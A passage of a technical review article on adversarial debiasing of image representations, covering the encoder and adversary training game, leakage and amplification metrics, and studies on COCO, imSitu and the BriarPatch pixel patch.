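# Adversarial debiasing of image representations: removing protected attributes while keeping task performance

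## The problem, the adversarial game and how results are measured

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its internal representation of a person reveals as little as possible about a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age. In computer vision, this representation, or embedding, is a vector of numbers that one part of the model, the encoder, computes from an image for later layers or other users. While the encoder trains, a second network, the training adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation. The encoder learns to make those predictions fail while keeping the representation useful for its intended task. The method dates from the mid-2010s. It is fairly easy to run, but checking whether it worked is harder, and much of the later literature is about that check.

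### Why a representation reveals gender

*BriarPatches* (Gritsenko, D'Amour and colleagues, 2018) uses an off-the-shelf classifier that scores every image on 6,012 labels, including "man" and "woman". Anyone who receives the full list of scores can therefore read off perceived gender. Deleting those two scores would not remove all the information about gender, because other labels, such as "athlete", are correlated with it in the training photographs.

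The leak does not require such a correlation. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to predict gender from about 23,000 face photographs in which gender and race were almost unrelated. They then trained another classifier to predict race from the network's last hidden layer. It was 62.18% accurate, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Accuracy was still 60.81% to 61.99% when the original network was trained on faces of only one race. Features learned for one task on faces are apparently useful for others. In large modern encoders, the leak can be nearly total. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), simple classifiers predicted gender with around 99.9% accuracy from the face representations of most of the models, including the image-and-caption model CLIP.

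A representation that reveals gender can lead to harm in two ways. Suppose a company buys representations of photographs to find people who might want running shoes. It could train a gender classifier on them and use the predictions for something else, such as showing a job advertisement only to men. The second kind of harm can occur without bad intent. If more men than women in the training photographs are labelled "athlete", a classifier that learns the label from the representation may use gender as a shortcut and overlook women who are athletes. Being able to predict gender from the representation doesn't show that the classifier uses it this way. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, stress that a representation containing only task-relevant features can still reveal the group, because those features differ between groups.

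*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the situation as a sale. A data owner computes representations from its images and sells them to vendors. An indifferent vendor wants only accurate predictions, while an adversarial vendor wants to discriminate. The more general terms for these buyers are "recipient" and "attacker". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, in which hospitals share medical-image embeddings in place of scans. The attacker has the released embeddings and already knows the protected attribute for some of the people in the release, as a participating hospital would for its own patients. It trains a classifier on those people and uses it to predict the attribute for the rest, without needing access to the encoder.

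### The game and one training step

Three networks take part: the encoder, a task classifier that predicts "athlete" from the representation, and the training adversary that predicts gender from the same representation. Write T for the task classifier's loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse, and A for the adversary's loss on the protected attribute. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The aims are then:

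- training adversary: minimize A
- task classifier: minimize T
- encoder: minimize T − λA

The trade-off weight is λ. Here a larger λ favours removal, because A enters the encoder's objective with a minus sign, so the objective improves when the adversary does badly. The term T is needed because without it the encoder could optimise the objective by giving every photograph the same vector, which would hide gender perfectly but make the representation useless.

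If there are equal numbers of men and women and the representation contains no information about gender, the adversary's best strategy is to answer "50%" every time, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69 per image. A higher loss does not mean the attribute is better hidden, because if the adversary is wrong more often than chance, its answers still carry information about gender, and reversing them would recover it.

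Notation varies between papers. In some, the adversary maximizes a score instead of minimizing a loss, and the encoder minimizes that score, but the game is the same. The position of the weight λ matters more in practice. Gritsenko and colleagues attach it to the term that preserves the model's original output, so a larger λ in their work means less removal. They also replace the adversarial game with a relaxed objective, the distance between the two groups' average representations.

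*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the standard way to run the adversarial game with ordinary training software. Backpropagation works from a network's output back to its input and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. One step of the adversarial version works as follows.

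1. Draw a batch of photographs, each with an "athlete" label and a gender label.
2. Run the encoder, and give its vectors to both the task classifier and the adversary. Compute T and A.
3. Move the task classifier's weights so as to lower T, and the adversary's weights so as to lower A.
4. Send both gradients on to the encoder. The gradient of A passes through a gradient reversal layer, which does nothing on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The encoder therefore receives the gradient of T minus λ times the gradient of A, and takes its own step.

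To see what the reversal does, suppose that for one encoder weight the gradient of T is 0.3 and the gradient of A is 0.5. Lowering this weight would help the task classifier and help the adversary even more. With λ = 1 the encoder receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the weight goes up, which hurts the task classifier slightly and the adversary more. With λ = 0.2 the encoder receives 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the weight goes down, which helps the task classifier but also helps the adversary. Training repeats this calculation for thousands of weights at every step. The gender labels are needed only during training; afterwards the owner can discard the adversary and run the encoder on photographs without gender labels.

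### Where the method came from

Ganin and Lempitsky trained the encoder to hide which collection an image came from, rather than a personal characteristic, so that a network trained on one collection, such as synthetic images, would work on another. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2016) applied the idea to fairness, hiding gender in census records and race in hospital records. In a separate experiment, they removed printed text from photographs of faces. Half of the training photographs had text at a random position, and the network never saw the same face with and without it. They left the harder problem of removing gender from a face for later work.

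Their training alternated between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, and they found the two hard to balance. The encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. This alternating training is not guaranteed to converge.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, studied how the choice of training data for the adversary affects fairness. They used gradient reversal on census data, with income above $50,000 as the task and gender as the protected attribute. Training the adversary on people of all incomes trains the encoder to hide gender for everyone, while training it only on high earners trains the encoder to hide gender within that group, which corresponds to a different definition of fairness. Data with equal numbers of men and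 women gave a stronger and more stable effect than the skewed original mix, but reduced accuracy more. Training the adversary on as few as 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, made a marked difference, which is encouraging where attribute labels are expensive to collect.

Madras and colleagues explained why defeating an adversary should also protect against recipients the owner has never met. An attacker's score is the share of men it recognizes as men, plus the share of women it recognizes as women, minus one, so guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1. If a classifier built on the representation labels 60% of the men and 40% of the women as athletes, the gap between the groups is 0.2. An attacker could copy this classifier and answer "man" whenever it answers "athlete". The attacker would be right about 60% of the men and 60% of the women, so its score would be 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2,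 the same as the gap. The best possible attacker scores at least as much. The same argument applies to any classifier built on this representation, so none can have a larger gap than the best attacker's score.

The argument is correct, but it applies to the best possible attacker, and training produces only one adversary, which may be weak. If a weak adversary scores low, a stronger one may still recover the protected attribute. Madras and colleagues tested their encoder by freezing it and training a separate network on its output. On health-insurance records, that network predicted whether patients were above or below 70 with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% when the encoder was trained without a fairness term and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. The fairness term removed most, but not all, of the network's advantage over guessing.

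### Adversary AUC and average precision

An evaluation has to report both separability, which is how well an attacker can use the representation to tell the protected groups apart, and performance on the intended task. The most useful measure of separability is the adversary AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the attacker gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, with a tie counting as half. Image-labelling studies often measure task performance with average precision (AP). Both measures depend only on how a classifier ranks the images. The table ranks six photographs twice, once by an attacker's score for "man" and once by a task classifier's score for "athlete".

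| Rank | Attacker's list | Task classifier's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | athlete |
| 2 | man | not an athlete |
| 3 | woman | athlete |
| 4 | man | athlete |
| 5 | woman | not an athlete |
| 6 | woman | not an athlete |

Three men and three women make nine man-woman pairs. The men at ranks 1 and 2 are above all three women, which gives six correct pairs, and the man at rank 4 is above two women, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the adversary AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0.3 reveals as much as 0.7, because the attacker can reverse the ranking.

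Average precision (AP), computed here on the other list, is the mean of the precision at each rank where a true athlete appears. At rank 1 the classifier has found one athlete in one photograph, a precision of 1. At rank 3 it has found two in three (0.67), and at rank 4 three in four (0.75). The mean of these three values is 0.81. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, the share of all athletes found so far. The mean of AP over many labels is called mAP.

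A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes, but its AP is roughly the share of positive images. An AP of 0.3 is therefore poor for a common label but may be good for a rare one, and an AP after debiasing is best compared with the AP for the same label before it. Many studies report an attacker's accuracy instead of its AUC, and accuracy must also be read against group sizes. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment, the attacker predicted race with 62.18% accuracy, while always guessing the largest group would have given 42.52%.

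### Demographic parity and equalized odds

How hiding a protected attribute relates to treating groups fairly depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so the classifier must label the same share of men and women as athletes. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true label, so the classifier must correctly identify the same share of athletes in both groups and wrongly label the same share of non-athletes. When the share of athletes differs between the groups, a classifier that meets one requirement generally fails the other. For example, if half of the men and a fifth of the women are athletes, a classifier that labels everyone correctly satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity.

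| | 100 men, 50 athletes | 100 women, 20 athletes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1: labels "athlete" | 50 | 20 |
| Classifier 1: athletes found | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| Classifier 1: others wrongly labelled | 0 of 50 | 0 of 80 |
| Classifier 2: labels "athlete" | 35 | 35 |
| Classifier 2: athletes found | 35 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| Classifier 2: others wrongly labelled | 0 of 50 | 15 of 80 |

Classifier 1 makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Classifier 2 satisfies demographic parity exactly, but only by labeling 15 male athletes as non-athletes and 15 female non-athletes as athletes.

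Parikh and colleagues connect these definitions to representations. If the vectors have the same distribution for men and women, every classifier that uses only the vectors satisfies demographic parity. If the vectors have the same distribution for men and women among athletes, and also among non-athletes, every such classifier satisfies equalized odds. An owner who completely hides gender therefore enforces demographic parity, intentionally or not. To aim at equalized odds instead, Madras and colleagues give the adversary the true task label along with the representation, so that hiding information the label already implies doesn't improve the encoder's training objective.

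Parikh and colleagues measured this conflict on Dutch, a standard tabular benchmark, after dropping half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. They removed the protected attribute with invertible networks rather than an adversary. When they matched the groups across the whole population, the AUC of newly trained attackers fell from 0.77 to 0.52 and the demographic-parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the task AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.71. When they matched the groups only within each true label, the task AUC stayed at 0.89 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.03, but the parity gap remained at 0.27. The conflict was milder on chest X-rays, where hiding sex across the whole population halved the equalized-odds gap for diagnosing edema, from 0.10 to 0.05. However, attackers still reached an AUC of 0.62, so the removal was far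 from complete.

### Why the training adversary's failure proves little

Towards the end of a successful run, the training adversary typically performs at chance. This result can be misleading because the encoder has been trained against that particular adversary, which has had to learn from vectors that change at every step. Its failure may be due more to those changes than to what the vectors contain. A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on its output, so that the vectors stay fixed while the classifier learns.

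Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured the difference in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They used tweets rather than images, but with the set-up described above of an encoder, a task classifier, an adversary and gradient reversal. The tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race (which the data set infers from location and wording), gender and age. All classes were balanced, so guessing scored 50%. In the sentiment experiment, the training adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

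| Task and attribute | Fresh attacker, ordinary encoder | Fresh attacker, debiased encoder | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In all four settings, the training adversary's accuracy ended near 50%. Debiasing removed some information about the protected attributes, more for race than for gender or age, but far less than the adversary's score suggested. Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. In the sentiment experiment, using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task could not be trained at all.

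A follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments and also tested the attackers on other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. There, accuracy mostly fell to about 50%, including for attackers on the ordinary encoder. One of these recognized age 67.86% of the time in the original collection but only 50.63% on blogs. Much of what the attackers had learned was specific to one sample, which is a good reason to test attackers on people and sources they have not trained on. The drop offers limited reassurance, because an attacker with some labels from the new source would train there instead. The replication also leaves out race, where Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leakage from the representation.

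Song and Shmatikov report the same pattern for images. After adversarial training, their gender classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.38% to 90.15%. A new attacker with the adversary's architecture predicted race correctly 53.28% of the time, down from 62.18% but well above the 42.52% expected from guessing. Another attacker reached 59.38% by training its own network on other labelled faces and learning to translate the debiased vectors into that network's vectors. Raising the trade-off weight in favour of removal increased the attacker's accuracy on these faces.

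A claim of removal should therefore rest on a fresh attacker, a new classifier that the evaluator trains after freezing the encoder and tests on unseen people. The evaluator should compare its results with guessing and with the same attacker on the original representation. One attacker is rarely enough, since different kinds of classifier detect different patterns. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer of the most similar known cases, were close to random on patients' race for almost all the models, but a small neural network could still predict it, so testing with nearest neighbours alone would have missed the leak. A single good training run is also weak evidence. On a synthetic problem in *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), adversarial training with 100 different random seeds rarely produced a representation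 from which the attribute could not be recovered.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that an encoder has removed the attribute. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) point out that a deterministic network, meaning one without randomness, cannot destroy information about the attribute if its layers send different inputs to different outputs. It can only make the information harder to read. The theorem assumes infinite numerical precision and does not cover ReLU, the common layer function that sets negative values to zero, so it does not apply to every vision encoder. To test how much this matters in practice, they ran about 110,000 automated searches for the best possible attacker, across eight methods and six data sets. They concluded that deterministic methods have "serious issues" in removing the attribute, even where the representations look fair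 at first. If a newly trained attacker recovers the attribute, the encoder has not removed it, but if the attacker fails, a different attacker or one with more data might still succeed.

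## Removing gender from object and action recognition: COCO and imSitu

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used adversarial debiasing to remove gender from networks that recognize objects and actions in everyday photographs. They checked the removal by training fresh attackers on the networks' final predictions rather than on the internal representation, which limits what the results can show.

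Wang and colleagues used two public photo collections. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object, often several per image, while imSitu has one activity label per image, such as "cooking". They kept only images of people and left out the label "person". That gave them 22,826 training images from COCO (71% showing men) and 24,301 from imSitu (58% showing men). They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained to classify photographs from a larger collection, on each one. In most experiments the network predicted only the objects or the activity, not gender.

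### Dataset leakage, model leakage and bias amplification

COCO photographs of plates show more women than men, so the label "plate" is a clue to a person's gender. Dataset leakage measures the strength of such clues as the accuracy of an attacker that predicts gender from an image's true labels. Model leakage is the accuracy of another attacker, which predicts gender from the network's output for the image. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On COCO, dataset leakage was 67.72% and model leakage was 70.46%. On imSitu, dataset leakage was 68.26% and model leakage was 76.93%.

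A network can also exaggerate a pattern in its training data, which is known as bias amplification. In imSitu, women appear as cooking twice as often as men, but trained networks predict cooking for women three times as often. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues could not simply subtract dataset leakage from model leakage, because the network makes mistakes and the true labels contain none. Mistakes normally blur the clues to gender. They therefore flipped true labels at random until the corrupted labels were only as accurate as the network's predictions, and trained an attacker on those. Their measure of accuracy here was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the COCO network the calculation is:

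- F1 of the network's predictions: 53.75
- attacker's accuracy from the true labels: 67.72%
- attacker's accuracy from true labels corrupted to the same F1: 60.53%
- attacker's accuracy from the network's output: 70.46%
- bias amplification: 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points

Most of this figure comes from the correction for mistakes. Without it, the difference would be 70.46 − 67.72 = 2.74 points. The result therefore depends on the assumption that an unbiased network would make random mistakes, which real networks don't. For example, a network that confuses forks with knives makes an error unrelated to gender, and its output still suggests a kitchen. The comparison is also uneven because the attacker on the network gets raw scores, which show how confident the network is about every object, while the attacker on the labels gets only a yes or no for each. Some amplification could thus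 appear even if the network made no use of gender.

### Why balancing the data was not enough

An obvious remedy is to train on data in which every object appears equally often with men and with women. Wang and colleagues removed images from COCO until no object appeared more than α times as often with one gender as with the other. They made versions with α set to 3, 2 and 1, although the strictest version got down only to 1.08.

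| COCO training data | Men, women | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification (points) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,225, 6,601 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 9.93 | 58.23 |
| α = 3 | 10,876, 6,598 | 62.00% | 67.78% | 10.28 | 57.04 |
| α = 2 | 8,885, 6,588 | 56.77% | 64.45% | 9.73 | 56.21 |
| α = 1 | 3,078, 3,078 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 10.37 | 48.23 |

With the strictest balancing, the true labels carried almost no information about gender, but amplification was slightly higher than on the full data. On imSitu, dataset leakage fell from 68.26% to 53.99%, while amplification rose from 20.47 to 21.63 points. Balancing did reduce model leakage on COCO by 7.24 points, but it also left only 6,156 training images, and a network trained on so few images was much worse at recognizing objects.

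Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many unlabelled features in photographs. If the training images show equal numbers of men and women cooking, often with unlabelled children in the kitchen, the network can learn to treat a child as evidence of cooking. Children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, so the network will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing the 80 labelled kinds of object does not balance unlabelled features such as these.

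In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) later showed how widespread such clues are by training networks to predict the gender labels from intact and altered COCO images. With intact images, the AUC was 0.934. With the person hidden behind a black rectangle, it was still 0.708. A simple classifier given only the average red, green and blue values of each image reached 0.580, probably because many of the photographs of men show grassy sports fields. Using equal numbers of men and women changed little. These results make the unlabelled-features explanation plausible but don't prove it, because, as Meister and colleagues point out, a network trained for another task may not pick up every clue a gender classifier can find.

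### Removing gender at the image, conv4 and conv5

An adversary needs gender labels but no list of the features that correlate with gender, so it suits cases where those features are unlabelled. Wang and colleagues tried an adversary at three places in the network, including conv4 and conv5, the last two blocks of layers in ResNet-50. The adversary at conv4 has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by four ordinary layers. The adversary at conv5 has four layers and takes the block's whole output as one long vector. In both versions, a larger trade-off weight λ puts more emphasis on removing gender information.

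The third version removes gender from the photograph itself. A U-Net, a network whose output has the same height and width as its input image, computes a mask. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens or blacks out some pixels. A ResNet-18 then tries to predict gender from the masked image, while the ResNet-50 tries to recognize the objects or activity in it. The loss also penalizes any difference between the masked image and the original, which discourages the U-Net from hiding more than necessary.

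An untrained adversary would give the encoder useless gradients, so Wang and colleagues trained in stages. They first trained only the final classification layer until its performance stopped improving, then trained the adversary to predict gender. Finally, they turned on the adversarial loss and trained the whole network at a much lower learning rate. For the adversary, every batch contained equal numbers of men and women.

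For comparison, they used simpler methods to hide people, such as blurring the person or blacking out the face, the person's outline or a rectangle around the person. The outlines and rectangles came from human annotations, which the adversarial method does not need. They also added increasing amounts of random noise to the vector that the final layer receives. In the table, each group of three numbers gives model leakage, amplification in points, and mAP.

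| Method | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 70.46%, 9.93, 58.23 | 76.93%, 20.47, 41.02 |
| Face blacked out | 69.53%, 9.29, 55.93 | 75.69%, 19.78, 38.22 |
| Person blurred | 68.19%, 8.20, 55.06 | not tested |
| Outline blacked out | 65.72%, 5.96, 53.78 | not tested |
| Rectangle blacked out | 64.00%, 5.29, 47.42 | 63.14%, 10.08, 21.76 |
| Adversary at the image | 68.49%, 8.02, 56.14 | 71.32%, 15.49, 36.90 |
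| Adversary at conv4 | 66.66%, 6.54, 55.18 | 72.39%, 16.24, 38.81 |
| Adversary at conv5 | 64.92%, 4.57, 56.35 | 62.65%, 6.63, 38.91 |

The adversary at conv5 gave the best trade-off on both datasets, lowering mAP by 1.88 points on COCO and 2.11 on imSitu. Blacking out a rectangle around the person reduced model leakage slightly more on COCO but lowered mAP by 10.81 points, probably because the rectangle also covers objects the person is holding. With the person covered, the attacker still predicted gender correctly 64% of the time, which fits the finding that backgrounds reveal gender. Adversarial training was the only approach that consistently did better than adding noise, and performance did not drop much more for any one object or activity than for the others.

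Adversarial debiasing also worked on an older type of model that predicts gender together with the objects, reducing amplification from 12.85 to 4.81 points. With an earlier correction method, which keeps the predictions close to the gender ratios in the training data, amplification was 13.15 points.

The masked photographs are useful mainly because people can inspect them. In the published examples, the U-Net sometimes hides a face, sometimes clothing and sometimes the whole person. Meister and colleagues ran the method again on COCO and found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background. A labelled person fills only about 13% to 18% of a COCO image on average, so a mask that removed pixels at random would probably take an even larger share from the background. The U-Net does seem to remove people disproportionately, though less than the examples suggest. It also removed about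 a fifth of the background, and the objects it affected most often included trains, buses and horses, which the network is supposed to recognize.

### What the cuts of 53% and 67% measure

Wang and colleagues write that the adversary at conv5 reduced model leakage by over 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu. Their tables show that these percentages are reductions in amplification. Model leakage fell by less, even when measured only as the excess over the 50% that guessing would achieve.

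| | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 to 4.57, down 54% | 20.47 to 6.63, down 68% |
| Model leakage | 70.46% to 64.92% | 76.93% to 62.65% |
| Model leakage above 50% (points) | 20.46 to 14.92, down 27% | 26.93 to 12.65, down 53% |

Amplification is relevant to whether the network adds to the bias in its training data, while model leakage is the relevant measure for keeping gender private. Model leakage on COCO remained substantial, partly because the true labels are themselves correlated with gender. A network that labelled every object perfectly would have a model leakage of about 67.72%, the same as the true labels, so on this data any method that hides gender better than that must also get some objects wrong.

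Combining the adversary with balanced training data brought model leakage closer to chance, at 54.91% on COCO and 57.49% on imSitu. However, mAP was much lower than for the original networks, falling from 58.23 to 43.71 on COCO and from 41.02 to 30.78 on imSitu, mostly because the training sets were smaller.

None of these figures measures leakage from the conv5 representation, where the adversary was applied. An attacker who has the conv5 features can compute the network's output from them, and so can do at least as well as one who has only the output, and perhaps considerably better, because the features contain far more numbers. Wang and colleagues report no attack on the features, so their results support a claim about what the predictions reveal, but a company that shares conv5 vectors could not rely on them.

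In the ordinary network, before any debiasing, model leakage on COCO was fairly stable across attacker designs. Seven attackers, with one to four layers and between a quarter and all of the training data, scored between 68.54% and 71.03%. The choice of attacker may matter more after debiasing, when the encoder has been trained against one particular design. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment on faces, two attackers on the same debiased representation differed by six percentage points.

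### Gender labels taken from captions

All these measurements depend on gender labels that come from other people's descriptions of the photographs. Wang and colleagues derived the COCO labels from the captions and the imSitu labels from annotations of who performs the activity. They treated gender as binary because the annotations were binary.

Meister and colleagues describe one version of the caption rule, in which a COCO image counts as male if at least two of its five captions contain a word such as "man" or "boy", and as female if at least two contain a word such as "woman" or "girl". The rule discards images whose captions contain both kinds of word. Its labels agreed 85.4% of the time with those that Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) collected for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* by asking workers to judge the person in the image. The workers also judged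 perceived, binary gender, and Zhao and colleagues call such annotations "fundamentally imperfect".

The errors are systematic, which is a bigger problem than their number. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, found that caption writers often guess gender from the setting. One image shows a motorcyclist whose gender can't be determined, yet three of the five captions include the word "man". If caption writers tend to do this, an attacker can predict the gender label from the motorcycle alone. Part of the dataset leakage then comes from the writers' assumptions. An adversary trained on such labels will also push the network to remove information about motorcycles, whoever is riding them.

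### Tests with newer networks

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, retested the adversarial method on COCO with 51 kinds of object and three networks, two of them more recent than ResNet-50. They averaged the results over five training runs. Their "leakage" is the difference between model and dataset leakage, so it is listed here as amplification, although they weight each correct answer by the attacker's confidence. Their own alternative replaces the person in each photograph with a computer-generated man in one copy and a computer-generated woman in another. Every background, including its unlabelled parts, then appears equally often with men and women. The table gives amplification, then mAP.

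| Network | No debiasing | Adversarial | Generated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4, 66.4 | 3.3, 63.3 | 7.5, 66.0 |
| Swin-T | 14.3, 72.8 | 4.4, 67.8 | 8.4, 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.2, 76.3 | 4.7, 69.6 | 8.2, 75.5 |

The adversarial method achieved the lowest amplification on all three networks, cutting it by about 70% to 75%, which supports the original finding. But it lowered mAP more than Wang and colleagues had found, and the drop was larger for better networks, rising from 3.1 points on ResNet-50 to 6.7 on ConvNeXt-B. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the adversary removes some information about objects along with gender. Using generated people reduced amplification less but lowered mAP by under one point, though only when all the training images contained generated people. When the researchers mixed real and generated images, the networks learned to associate traces of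 the editing with gender.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, applied the adversary to a different kind of classifier. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "piano" or "whiteboard", and then predicts the activity from those scores alone. The language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP scored the images on them. They used 20,792 imSitu images of the 200 most common activities, and 51.9% of the images showed men. One version of the model limits how many concepts have a large weight in the final layer ("sparse"), and another keeps only the highest-scoring concepts for each image ("top-k"). A third classifier predicts the activity directly from CLIP's image embedding.

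| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | Amplification in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding, no concepts | 44.10%, 42.83% | 8.68, 7.21 |
| Concepts, sparse | 41.51%, 40.06% | 8.19, 6.87 |
| Concepts, top-k | 43.35%, 42.69% | 7.84, 6.29 |

Tong and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, but their own figures give a range of 0.66 to 1.45. They also report that their best model reduces amplification by 28%, from 8.68 points for the classifier with neither concepts nor debiasing to 6.29 for the debiased top-k model. The adversary by itself reduced amplification by 16% to 20%. They report only amplification, so readers can't calculate how much model leakage above chance remained.

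These reductions are much smaller than the 68% that Wang and colleagues achieved on imSitu. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues debiased only the layer that turns concepts or embeddings into activities, while Wang and colleagues trained the whole network against the adversary. The CLIP embedding stayed the same, so anyone given it could predict gender as well as before.

They also tried deleting concepts linked to gender, including "a necktie" and "a blouse". Retraining the model without these concepts did not reduce amplification, and they suspect that the model got the same information from the remaining concepts. Balancing labelled objects ran into much the same difficulty. Setting the deleted concepts to zero in an already trained model reduced amplification by 0.3 to 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6.

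### Criticism of the amplification measure

A network can strengthen the association between women and cooking by predicting cooking too often in images of women, or by predicting women too often in images of cooking. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticized an earlier measure, based on how often labels and genders occur together, for conflating different types of amplification. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, extended the objection to the leakage-based measure, which also gives a single number for both directions. The objection matters for models that predict gender, but it applies less to the main results above, because those networks predicted only objects or activities and so could amplify bias in only one direction.

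The problem is more serious for image captions, which usually mention a person's gender. LIC, a version of the leakage-based measure for captions, uses an attacker that predicts gender from the caption. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) hid more and more of the person from the captioning model BLIP, so it relied increasingly on the background to determine gender. LIC did not follow this trend, going from 11.26 with intact images to 8.95, then 10.78, and finally 0.14 when a rectangle covered the whole person.

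Tokas and colleagues also object to measuring an absolute difference. A rise in leakage from 0 to 0.05 counts the same as one from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first introduces a bias that the data did not contain. Their alternative measure divides the difference by the sum of the two values, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. One drawback is that it can classify data as biased because groups differ in size, for example when 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a quarter of each group is hired.

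Their experiments also raise doubts about whether the leakage-based measure reliably detects hidden bias. In one experiment, they took gender-balanced COCO images with and without sinks and altered a single pixel as a hidden clue to whether a sink was present. They planted the clue more often in images of men with sinks and women without them. The network learned to use the clue. At the weakest of four settings, its accuracy was 71.20% on test images with the altered pixels and 55.34% on those without. This should have made it predict sinks more often for men, but the leakage-based measure was zero at all four settings.

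On imSitu, too, their version of the measure was within 0.003 of zero for all nine networks, with or without balancing, whereas Wang and colleagues had found amplification of about 20 percentage points. The two teams used different attackers and trained different networks, and the attackers may also have received the predictions in different forms. Tokas and colleagues found that, on imSitu, changing only the attacker's width made an absolute difference in predictability unstable. Amplification figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a reduction is most convincing when it is measured with the same attacker before and after debiasing.

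## A relaxed objective tested in pixel space: the BriarPatch on OpenImages

Wang and colleagues could retrain the networks they wanted to debias, but people who upload photographs usually control only the pixels. Gritsenko and colleagues designed the BriarPatch for these users. It is a small round pattern that a user pastes onto a photograph so that a fixed network's output reveals less about gender. The team computed the pattern with a relaxed objective that needs no adversary, so the experiment also tests how well this objective replaces the adversarial game.

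The network is Inception V3, the 6,012-label classifier described earlier, trained on the public photo collection OpenImages. For each photograph, it outputs a list of logits, one per label, which serves as the representation. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The patch protects only against someone who receives only the logits. The data owner, who runs the network, has the photograph, and anyone who looks at it can still see the person.

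Earlier work on adversarial patches had shown that a pasted pattern can change a classifier's prediction. Gritsenko and colleagues pasted theirs at a random position and angle during training, so that it would work wherever a user put it. Computing the pattern requires access to the network and a set of photographs with gender labels, but users can then paste the same pattern onto any photograph without either.

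### The full game and its two relaxations

The full game resembles the one between encoder and adversary, except that the pixels of the patch change and the network's weights stay fixed. Let S be the attacker's success at predicting gender from the logits of patched photographs, and let R be the original classifier's loss on the other labels. The aims are then:

- attacker: maximize S
- patch: minimize S + λR

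Gritsenko and colleagues call S a classification loss, but the attacker maximizes it, so the formula makes sense only if S measures success. Because λ multiplies the task term, a larger λ means less removal. *Toward Privacy and Utility Preserving Image Representation* (Mosallanezhad, Silva and colleagues, 2020) instead applies its weight β to the adversary's loss, so a larger β means more removal. On two face photo datasets, its method lowered a gender classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 65–68%, while face-matching accuracy fell from about 90% to about 78%.

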